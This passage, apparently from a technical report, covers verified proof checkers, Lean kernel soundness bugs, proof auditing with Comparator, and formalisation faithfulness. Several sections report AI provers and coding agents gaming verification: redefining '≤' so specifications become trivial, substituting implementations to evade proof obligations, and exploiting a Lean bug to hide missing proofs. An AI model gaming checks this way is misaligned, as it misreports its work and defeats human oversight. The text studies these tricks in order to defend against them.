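Other SMT checkers require more trust. *PICID* (2025) describes Alethe, a standard format in which each step names a rule and its premises, and notes that the widely used checker Carcara is not formally verified. The checker Ethos verified 98% of the proofs in an evaluation in *Lean-SMT* (2025), but its trusted base includes a file that defines the solver's proof rules. SMTCoq has a verified checker but supports only part of Alethe. Certificates can also contain holes, which are steps without a justification. Ethos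 and Lean-SMT check every step except these. In Philipp's format, a hole always fails, so a proof that depends on one is never certified.

### A system that trusts no solver by default

Philipp's system includes more than a single checker. AI agents, almost all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every specification, proof and program in it. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs.

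For each type of certificate, the agents began with a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle that defines what the formulas mean and what a checker may accept. They used Isabelle to prove that whatever the checker accepts is true and to generate a reference checker from the definitions. Separate agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. When both checkers run, a false certificate has to pass two programs with different proofs and compilers. Formulas about fixed-width binary numbers (bit-vectors) and floating-point numbers have only one checker.

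After review, the system freezes the specification. Agents that implement it can report, with evidence, that it is unworkable, but they cannot edit it. This stops them from weakening the specification to make their own code pass, but it does not show that the specification says what somebody meant. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count, so a different agent repeats every test from a clean copy.

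Every program also comes with a trust manifest, a list of what the guarantee still depends on and why. It covers every unproved assumption in a proof, every unverified program that reads input and every tool whose output nothing checks. A separate tool compares the assumptions in the code with the list and fails if they differ. A manifest for the payroll agent, with Philipp's SAT checkers in place, might read:

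- the language model's translation of the access rules into clauses;
- the grammar that determines how the checker reads the clause file;
- the definitions of a clause, a model and a valid step;
- the proof assistant's kernel, which can have bugs of its own, and the compilers;
- the code that prints the verdict and the language model's reading of it;
- the decision that this verdict justifies lifting the block.

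The solver is not on the list. The definitions for the SAT checkers take up only 26 lines of Isabelle and 276 lines in the Verus copy. Across all the formats, the specifications and their copies total about 5,000 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust.

The theorem for the fast SAT checker also covers more than usual. Let b be the bytes of the input file:

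accepted ⟹ there is a formula f such that parse(b) = f and f has no model.

The Coq theorem starts from clauses that are already in memory, so a program that misreads the file could give a wrong result without contradicting the theorem. Philipp's theorem also covers reading the file and relies on a reviewed grammar for the format. The agents also verified the code that chooses which verdict to print. Deliberate changes to an earlier version had produced a checker that passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

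### What the system certified

Philipp's agents extended z3, the solver behind Verus, to write certificates. They then ran Verus on 20 Rust packages, which produced 3,726 queries. Both SMT checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of these, and a separate bit-vector checker accepted those for the other 16.

Three of the 20 packages were the Rust checkers themselves, so relying on those checkers alone would have been circular. Every certificate the system accepted also passed a checker that does not depend on Verus, either the Isabelle reference checker or the bit-vector checker, which is also built in Isabelle. The chain of trust therefore starts at Isabelle's kernel, which remains in the trusted base.

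The certificates do not cover Verus's translation of code into queries. For each query, the system recomputes the last stage of that translation and compares the result with the text that z3 received. This check also succeeded for all 3,726 queries. The earlier stages, which start from the Rust code, are unchecked and must be trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs in those stages that let Verus accept a false statement. In these cases z3 answers correctly and the certificate is valid, but Verus has given z3 the wrong query.

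The system also covers answer-set programming, a form of logic programming with rules like those in the company's directory. A solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of facts that the rules support without circular justification. If the only reason to call Ana an auditor is that Ben is one, and the only reason to call Ben an auditor is that Ana is, then neither fact belongs in an answer set. Certificates need a special step to rule out such circles. They can show that no answer set exists or that a given one is optimal. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs of the solver clingo that produced output to check. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

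These certificates apply only after grounding, in which clingo replaces the variables in the rules with particular names. Philipp's system does not check that step. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) describes a proof format for grounding that records each change to the formulas, so that a checker can compare the final result with the grounder's output.

Certifying all the Verus queries took 1,345 seconds, including the check of the translation, while Verus took 1,405 seconds. The ratio varied a lot between packages. The answer-set checker's package took 545 seconds to certify and 75 to verify, so certification can much more than double the total time. For SAT proofs, Philipp's fast checker matched the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread and took 38% of lrat-trim's time with eight. Philipp's checker was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an older verified checker, but it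 relies on the Rust compiler, while cake_lpr's guarantee extends to the machine code. All the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

### Defects in solvers and checkers

Philipp compared widely used tools with the verified checkers, with another solver and with exhaustive enumeration, and found soundness defects in five solvers. In one case, involving its theory of finite sets, z3 returned "unsatisfiable" when asked for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is the one solution. The solver clasp, part of clingo, reported a best cost of (1, 2) for a problem that has a solution of cost (1, −2).

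Three proof checkers also accepted proofs that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. lrat-check accepted a final empty clause even when its hints led to no contradiction or it had no hints. It therefore accepted a proof that (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) has no model, although setting y to true satisfies it. lrat-trim mishandled clauses that are always true. drat-trim read −010 as octal because of the leading zero, which made it −8, so a file that required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false appeared to contradict itself.

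These programs are much smaller than solvers, so small size alone is not enough reason to trust a checker. An unverified checker's role also matters. A mistake in drat-trim leads to a rejection if drat-trim only writes hints for a verified checker that reads the original file, but to a false guarantee if drat-trim gives the final verdict. Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. By 21 November, clasp's maintainers had fixed both of its defects, and z3's maintainers had fixed two of its three.

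### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Philipp's most instructive case involves Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces proofs. SMT input files can add an assumption temporarily. The command "push" opens a scope, and "pop" closes it and discards every assumption made inside. Consider this sequence:

1. Declare a whole number x.
2. Push.
3. Assume x = 1.
4. Pop.
5. Assume x = 2.
6. Check whether the current assumptions are satisfiable.

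The only assumption left at step 6 is x = 2, so the answer should be "satisfiable". Sundance ignored the push and pop commands, kept both assumptions and answered "unsatisfiable". It also supplied a proof, which Philipp's verified SAT checker accepted. The proof was valid, since x cannot be both 1 and 2, but it was for a different problem from the one Sundance was given.

The payroll agent could hit the same failure if it queried the solver with the temporary block among its assumptions, then removed the block and queried again. If the solver had kept the block, it could return "unsatisfiable" with a valid certificate, even though the result held only because of the removed block.

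The remedy is to tie the certificate to the input that the checker itself reads. In Philipp's SMT checkers, a proof counts as certified only if every assumption it uses is in force in the original file at the point of the query. Otherwise, the checker reports only that the proof's assumptions contradict each other. Proof-carrying code follows the same rule when the host derives the formula itself, and McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker keep a private copy of the input. An LRAT certificate does not repeat the original clauses, so it cannot supply altered ones. For the payroll agent, the program that translates the access rules should write a file and give it to both the solver and the checker. The agent should store that file with the verdict and never check a certificate against a version of the problem written by the solver.

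This rule still depends on the trusted programs reading the file the same way. Four of the six reviews of Philipp's translation check found faults. In one, two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently, so the system certified a false result. The agents' own tests had fully passed every time. Philipp now compares how the two programs read the same files.

### Testing the safeguards

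Philipp also planted defects in the system to test its safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools around them, which protect the specifications and enforce the project's procedures, let defects through in six places. After repairs, they stopped every planted defect. However, one of the project's own agents had compiled most of the list of defects, and the repairs targeted the defects on it, so the second result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle attacks that nobody had thought of. The tools also run with the agents' own permissions, so they cannot be guaranteed to stop an agent that tries to disable them.

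The score of 3,726 out of 3,726 does not predict how much of somebody else's code the system could certify, because the agents developed the certificate format to cover these 20 packages. Queries that use strings, for example, fall outside the format. Of the 20 packages, 17 were small examples written for a tutorial or to explore Verus's features, and the other three were the checkers.

The agents that wrote and reviewed the system all ran models from one family, so they may share blind spots. This matters less for proofs, because different programs check the two versions. Nothing comparable limits shared mistakes in specifications or in the unverified programs that read input. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. One input reader, which handles bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, has no second version. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors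 into it, the agents' original tests missed 15, three of which could have led to false results. New tests catch all 18.

The soundness theorems also do not require a checker to accept anything. A program that rejected every certificate would satisfy them, as would one that rejected valid certificates only in special cases. Philipp uses examples and benchmarks to show that the checkers accept what they should. The payroll agent must therefore treat "not certified" as inconclusive. It should leave the block in place but must not conclude that a contractor can read the database.

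### Cryptographic certificates of validity

An LRAT certificate can run to gigabytes, and whoever checks it sees the entire proof. A succinct cryptographic proof is short and quick to check, and it can hide the data behind it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that agents attach such proofs to their actions. The method begins by turning a policy into a polynomial that equals 0 when the policy holds and is positive when it does not:

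- s = t becomes (s − t)².
- "φ and ψ" becomes the sum of their polynomials, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "φ or ψ" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.

A payroll policy might require that a user not be a contractor and either belong to the finance group or hold the audit role. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is c = 0 ∧ (f = 1 ∨ a = 1), which holds exactly when c² + (f − 1)²(a − 1)² equals 0. An auditor on the permanent staff who is not in the finance group has c = 0, f = 0 and a = 1, so the sum is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the policy holds. For a contractor with the same role, the sum is 1, so the policy does not hold.

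The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that it knows values for which the polynomial is 0. The certificate also identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system, which binds the proof to a particular request. Another company could confirm that a user met the policy without learning the user's role. But the proof shows only that suitable values exist, so the public data must tie those values to the company's directory. Otherwise, the agent could claim that a = 1.

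Gabbay's certificates don't establish that the policy was a good choice, that the translation into polynomials is correct, or that the proof system's settings were chosen properly. Unlike an LRAT check, their guarantee also depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small chance of error. The proposal had no full implementation as of mid-2026.

The payroll policy above concerns a single user, whose data can serve as the hidden values. When the solver's answer is "unsatisfiable", the hidden data would be the refutation. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) improves a protocol for proving to another party that a refutation exists without revealing it. A company might want this if its solver's proofs would reveal how the solver works. The protocol still reveals the formula, the number of proof lines and the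 size of the largest clause, so it would not keep the payroll rules secret.

Memory use is the main obstacle. Limited to 32 gigabytes, the original protocol certified 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition. Karthikeyan and colleagues raised this to 357 by giving every step a fixed number of smaller inferences. They chose old problems because newer ones tend to have much larger proofs, fewer of which would have fit in memory. Philipp's checkers, by contrast, handled LRAT files of up to 4.6 gigabytes on a laptop.

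Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) run an ordinary program and produce a short proof that it ran correctly, so nobody has to write polynomials for each policy. An agent could run a certificate checker inside a zkVM and send only the short proof. But the zkVM then becomes part of the trusted base, and the equations that define correct execution can be incomplete. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes a case where a missing equation allows both 4 and 7 as the result of 3 + 1. Someone could then produce a valid proof that a program ran correctly when it had computed something else.

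Such gaps occur in real systems. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. Bugs of this kind can make a zkVM accept invalid runs or reject valid ones. One of the eleven, in a system that had already passed audits, earned a $50,000 bounty. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) reports that a bug in a basic component, such as a wrong multiplication, can silently invalidate every proof a zkVM produces, and that several teams are now formally verifying these components. A company that runs the payroll agent on its own machines gets a stronger guarantee with fewer resources from an LRAT file and a verified checker. Cryptographic certificates make more sense when the party relying on the answer is not allowed to see the proof or the data, or lacks the resources to check a file of that size.

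## Auditing a machine-written proof

A verified checker is only as reliable as its soundness proof. AI agents wrote the proofs for Philipp's checkers, and no person reviewed them. The payroll company could be in the same position. Suppose it writes its access rules in a small formal language and asks a coding agent to write a program that translates them into clauses. The agent must also prove in Lean that, for every set of rules and every user, the clauses are true of the user exactly when the user complies with the rules. The agent returns several thousand lines of Lean and reports that they compile.

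Unlike an LRAT certificate, which is a list of numbers, a Lean proof is source code. Lean first interprets the notation and runs tactics, small programs that construct proofs. This produces a proof term, which spells out every step for the kernel to check. Authors can add their own notation and tactics, so their code runs on the auditor's machine before the kernel checks anything. In the manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model can produce a malicious proof without bad intentions, because if its training rewards proofs that compile, it may learn any trick that achieves this.

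An audit of such a proof has six steps:

1. Write the statement in a file that the prover cannot change.
2. Rebuild the proof in a clean, isolated environment.
3. Reject placeholders for missing proofs.
4. List the axioms that the proof uses, and allow only three.
5. Recheck the proof with an independent kernel.
6. Confirm that every tool is up to date.

Comparator automates much of this. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, built it for competitions in which language models write proofs.

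### Fixing the statement

The auditor writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, with a placeholder where the proof should go. The prover supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. According to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator checks that the two statements match and that every definition they depend on is the same in both files. A prover therefore can't prove an easier theorem under the original name.

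Comparing only the text of the two statements would miss some changes. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 software repositories, where they had to write code and prove in Lean that it met 2,705 specifications. One trick its grader looks for is a new definition of "≤" for floating-point numbers that makes every comparison true. If the agent gives this definition a high enough priority, it replaces the real one throughout the repository. The specifications still look the same, but those that rely on the comparison become trivial to prove. The kernel accepts the proofs because they are valid for the new definition. Comparator would reject them because "≤" refers to different definitions in the two files.

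A prover can also exploit statements that leave a definition for it to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the prover must choose a statement A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if A holds. The auditor expects A to be "true" or "false", but the prover can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and finish the proof in one line. Comparator accepts this proof, so its developers require an additional check, possibly by a person, of every solution that fills in a definition.

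The payroll company also leaves one definition, the translator, for the agent to write. During Vero's development, an agent exploited this kind of freedom in a program that finds the cheapest route through a network. It defined the program's result as whatever cost the specification counts as correct. No computer can run that definition, so the agent told Lean to run an ordinary route-finding algorithm in its place. Proofs about the definition were then trivial, but they proved nothing about the algorithm that ran. The algorithm was probably correct, because the submission gave the same results as the reference program on 20,440 generated networks.

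Checks of the statement, the axioms and the proof term all miss this substitution. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses it in its implementation files. SafeVerify, another tool that compares a submission with a target file, does not detect it. According to its page on Reservoir, concerned users should search the source code for the relevant keywords. The company should also run this search, because it will run the compiled translator, not the mathematical definition.

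### Rebuilding in a clean environment

In a code editor, Lean marks a theorem with two blue ticks when the kernel has accepted its proof. This is enough for everyday work, but an auditor shouldn't rely on ticks or compiled files from the prover's machine. Rebuilding the project exposes missing files and proofs that no longer compile, but a build can succeed without checking the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the project's main file normally has to import the file containing the proof for the build to check it.

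Code that runs during the build can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by reading the compiled files and passing the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it relies on the files having a valid structure, and an attacker could craft files that don't. If the build has compromised the machine, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

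Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change. It then exports the definitions and proofs as data and gives only that data to the kernel. Like an LRAT file, the exported proof can't run code. An auditor who compiles the solution before running Comparator loses the sandbox's protection, because the solution's code could already have altered the challenge file. The company's agent has probably built the project many times on its own machine, so the company should run the audit on a different one.

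The auditor must still trust the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and any ready-made copy of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The recommended command for running Comparator includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

### Placeholders and axioms

Lean programmers write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean treats the statement as proved so that they can continue working. Lean shows a warning only at the theorem that contains the placeholder. If the main theorem depends on an unfinished lemma in another file, the editor still marks the main theorem as proved with two blue ticks.

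Searching the source for `sorry` isn't reliable either. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, audited proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean, wrote for Putnam mathematics competition problems. Some proofs compiled and passed this search but still depended on a missing proof. Earlier work had found that the model exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0, where a proof-search command sometimes left a gap without declaring it. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 11 from a tree search guided partly by whether proofs compiled. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search method caused the difference.

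They found these gaps by listing each proof's axioms. Lean's `#print axioms` command follows a theorem through everything it depends on and reports each statement that Lean accepted without proof. A missing proof appears as the axiom `sorryAx`, even if the word `sorry` appears nowhere in the source. An audit should allow only these axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
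- `Quot.sound`: when a construction treats related objects as the same, those objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any type that has one.

Lean has seven standard axioms, so an audit that allowed "standard axioms" would be too loose. An author can also declare any statement as an axiom, and a false one makes every theorem provable. Program verifiers have a similar weakness. In Verus, a programmer can write `assume(false)` in a function, and Verus will then accept whatever comes after it, because a falsehood implies every statement.

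In Vero, where four agents attempted the specifications in two modes, the axiom check rejected 368 results. This was less than 2% of all results, but 232 of the rejections came from only four repositories. The usual reason was `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running a finite calculation as compiled code. The kernel accepts the answer without checking the calculation. In one case, GPT-5.5 used it to prove that converting each of 58 values to a character and back returns the original value. This is true, and the tactic is a legitimate part of Lean, but Ye and colleagues rejected the proof because accepting it would have meant trusting Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. In that run, 28 of the repository's 53 specifications failed for this reason. Most of the 368 rejections therefore show that a proof compiled without the kernel checking all of it, not that an agent tried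 to deceive the grader or made a false claim.

While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a mismatch in how Lean extracts part of a text. For a one-character piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how they combined the two results into a contradiction and used it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed the blue ticks that mark a proof as accepted.

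The kernel was not at fault. The axiom list exposed the trick because it contained a fourth axiom, which Lean had generated when the proof used `native_decide`. This axiom has had several names. Ye and colleagues describe it as `Lean.ofReduceBool`, it appears as `Lean.trustCompiler` in the manual for an earlier version of Lean, and its name in the Fermat example includes the theorem's name. A list of permitted axioms excludes all of them, while searching for one forbidden name could miss the others.

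### The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026

A kernel bug can let a false theorem pass the axiom check, because the kernel may accept an invalid proof that adds no axioms. On 22 July 2026, the Lean FRO fixed such a bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hostile code could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect Comparator.

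Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

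Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When Lean's kernel processed one unusual kind of data-type definition, it dropped an expression without checking it. Nanoda did check that expression, but an unrelated bug made it skip a different test. The disproof put an expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel left unchecked. Both bugs were in the programs, not in the rules of Lean's logic.

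On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. This bug was more serious than the earlier one because, according to Lean's notes for that release (2026), it could be exploited even when proofs were checked with Comparator. Keeping the statement fixed, rebuilding in a sandbox and listing the axioms would not have exposed it.

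An up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have rejected this disproof. Jeremy Chen had reported Nanoda's bug, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

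Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, would have been less useful as the second checker because it had the same bug as the official kernel. Its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. An auditor should therefore ask where a second kernel's code came from. Using a different programming language rules out some shared mistakes, but not those in a design that both programs follow.

The developers released further fixes on 10 August. Lean's August notes (2026) list another soundness bug that affected users of Comparator who did not also run an external checker. Comparator can now run Nanoda alongside the official kernel, but this option is off in the sample configuration. The company should turn it on, record the version of every tool with the verdict and keep the exported proof. When a new soundness fix appears, the company can recheck that file without rebuilding the project.

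### The arithmetic of redundant checkers

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs. If a second checker has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will wrongly accept one in a million invalid proofs.

Now suppose the checkers share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because one copied part of the other's design. The shared errors let through 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining errors coincide in 0.0009 × 0.0009 of cases, less than one in a million, which hardly changes the total. The pair's error rate is therefore about 100 times what simple multiplication gives. If a third checker has the same shared errors, the rate stays at about 1 in 10,000, whereas three independent checkers would reach one in a billion. Even if only 1 in 1,000 of the errors is shared, the rate for two checkers is about two in a million, double the rate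 for two independent checkers.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that two kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Lean's kernel and Nanoda did not share one, but the disproof of the Collatz conjecture still passed both.

A checker's error rate is an average over some collection of flawed proofs. The checker normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same proof, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means that about one in 1,000 of those proofs contains something it gets wrong. A prover that searches for accepted proofs doesn't pick from that collection at random. Once it finds a proof that exploits a bug in each of two checkers, both will normally accept that proof every time. Even if the bugs have independent causes, the search can select proofs that trigger both. Repeated attempts add to the risk, and training can too, because a model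 rewarded for one such proof becomes more likely to write others like it.

The chance that an accepted proof is valid also depends on how hard the theorem is. If a prover finds a valid proof of a routine lemma in half of its attempts, and two checkers accept 1 in 10,000 of the invalid ones, then about 1 in 10,000 accepted proofs is invalid. For a very hard theorem, the prover might find a valid proof only once in 10,000 attempts, and the checkers would then accept about as many invalid proofs as valid ones. If the statement is false, every accepted proof is invalid. A surprising result therefore needs more scrutiny than a routine one, even when the same checkers accept both.

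Using several checkers still helps against a prover that searches for flaws in them, because the prover has to find a flaw in every checker and exploit them all in one proof. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs. But this protection is weaker when the checkers are outdated, because a prover with access to public bug reports doesn't have to discover the bugs those versions still contain.

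### The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

The largest public test of these methods came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and acknowledged in the note not yet having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Referees had no conventional paper to read, so confidence in the result depended on the audit.

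The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They had run several checkers, including Lean's official kernel, on an inert export of the proof, so hostile code in the source files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Löb's theorem limits what such proofs can establish about Lean's rules themselves, but they can still rule out programming errors like those of July.

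Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt all the files and published a log of further checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean stopped on five files when it reached its limit on calculation steps, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The main theorems used only Lean's three permitted axioms. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched their intended statements. On 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the complete export, but the finished checks had found no errors.

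The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger than it was for the Collatz disproof. The Collatz file passed a faulty kernel and an outdated checker, while the Riemann proof passed several checkers, including one with its own soundness proof, after the July and August repairs. A single flaw in one program could not explain these results. The short running times also make it practical to repeat the checks after any future repair. Quick repairs matter less without these repeat checks, because fixing a kernel does not re-examine the proofs it has already accepted.

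The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. These rules concern the award of the prize, and the machine checks had already established that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms.

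The auditors also had an advantage that the payroll company lacks. Mathlib contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared, so they could compare Alpöge's theorem with it. Sutherland tested whether the theorem could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. No library defines what the company means by its access rules, so someone there has to write the challenge file from scratch.

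## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Whoever writes the payroll company's challenge file has to translate the staff handbook and the manager's question from English into logic. No proof can confirm that the translation is correct, because a proof only connects formal statements to each other. Someone could write the requirement in logic a second time and prove the two versions equivalent, but both might contain the same mistake. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel checks a proof but not whether the theorem matches the informal problem.

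Language models often change a statement's meaning when they formalise it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. A formula can compile and still have the wrong meaning, so *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a formalisation as correct only if it compiles and keeps the original meaning.

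### Four translations of one request

The company's three rules are ¬r ∨ f ∨ a (only the finance group and auditors can read payroll), ¬c ∨ ¬f (no contractor is in the finance group) and ¬c ∨ ¬a (no contractor holds the audit role). The agent adds clauses that describe a violation, and in each of these cases the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable":

- Faithful: the agent adds c and r. No contractor can read payroll.
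- Too weak: the agent adds c, ¬a and r, which asks only about contractors without the audit role. The answer is right today. But if the company later dropped the third rule, the agent would still find no violation, even though a contractor with the audit role could read the database.
- Vacuous: suppose a later page of the handbook says that external auditors are contractors who hold the audit role. The agent writes e for "is an external auditor", adds ¬e ∨ c and ¬e ∨ a, and leaves the third rule unchanged. It then adds e and r to ask whether an external auditor can read payroll. These premises contradict each other, because e requires the audit role and the third rule forbids it, so any question about external auditors would get the same answer.
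- A different question: the agent adds r, ¬f and ¬a, which asks whether anyone outside the finance group and the auditors can read payroll. Contractors do not come into it.

All four answers could come with valid certificates. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on this problem, in which an incorrect translation leaves the solver's verdict unchanged.

A formula can be dangerous because it is too weak or because it is too strong, depending on how it is used. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes formulas that a system enforces from formulas that it relies on as premises. An enforced formula must be at least as strong as the requirement, or it will let violations through. A premise must claim no more than what is true. The payroll agent's question about contractors without the audit role is too weak to enforce the manager's requirement. The agent's third rule, without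 the exception for external auditors, is too strong to serve as a premise.

### Checks that a solver can run

The check that takes the least work is to test whether the premises are satisfiable. The agent leaves out r and runs the solver on everything else. For the external auditor, the solver still returns "unsatisfiable", so the premises contradict each other and the original answer is not evidence about payroll. The rules on their own would pass this test, because they have a model in which nobody is an external auditor, so the agent has to repeat the test with the premises of each question.

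A real airline's refund rules produced the same contradiction in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates company policies into logic and compares chatbots' answers with them. Under the rules, passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but exceptions appear later in the document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the automatic translation kept the broad rule and missed the exceptions. When a chatbot said that a passenger the airline had refused to board could claim a refund, the service reported that the facts contradicted the policy and displayed the two conflicting rules.

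The next step is to test the formal statement on examples that must pass and examples that must fail. A contractor with the audit role who reads payroll must count as a violation, but neither the weak formula nor the formula that answers a different question counts this case. The rules should allow an external auditor to read payroll, but the contradictory rules exclude this. Both kinds of example are necessary because a formula that rejects everything passes every test that expects a rejection. People tend to test the cases they have already thought of, so Amazon's service uses a solver to generate more scenarios from the translated rules, and users say whether each outcome is right.

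The third check is mutation, which means deliberately changing something to see whether the verdict changes. In the faithful version, deleting any one of the three rules makes a violation possible. In the weak version, deleting the third rule doesn't change the verdict, and in the version that answers a different question, only deleting the first rule changes it. An unchanged verdict can also mean that a rule is redundant, so somebody has to investigate.

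*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. It automatically alters steps in an argument to make them invalid, then measures whether the formal versions are invalid too. A translator that silently repairs a bad step would do well on correct arguments but fail this test. Checking only whether a formal statement is true isn't enough either. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that some existing methods catch false statements but miss true ones that differ from the intended statement.

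### Translating the formula back

A language model can translate the formula back into English for the person who made the request. The manager would see what went wrong on reading "Can a contractor without the audit role read payroll?" Amazon's service instead produces such text from fixed templates, so that a model cannot introduce new errors in the translation.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates the check. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, with up to three attempts per rule.

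They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and the area of law, 45% to 67% of the rules passed at first and 79% to 86% after repair. A separate, much smaller model compared the English versions and classed about 16% of the passing rules as unrelated to the original or contradicting it, compared with 29% of the failing ones. This model is unreliable on legal text, so one of the authors also judged 25 formalisations without seeing the solver's verdict. One of the 14 that had passed had a minor error, as did three of the 11 that had failed. Passing is some evidence of faithfulness, but in this small sample most of the formalisations that failed were faithful too.

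The weak payroll formula would pass the round trip. It translates back into a question about contractors without the audit role, and that question translates into the same formula again. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first translation drops a condition and nothing later restores it, the two formulas agree and both are wrong. A builder who uses the round trip should therefore also compare the formula's English translation with the original request.

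### Comparing several formalisations

Another check is to produce several formulas from the same request and have a solver test whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, either at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous, and the solver can supply a case where one formula is true and another is false.

Agreement is less informative, especially when one model wrote all the formulas. Samples from one model share the same training, prompt and habits, such as a default reading of "not". If the model consistently takes "contractor" to exclude auditors, ten samples will agree on the weak formula. Repeated sampling measures how stable the model's interpretation is, and a stable interpretation can be wrong.

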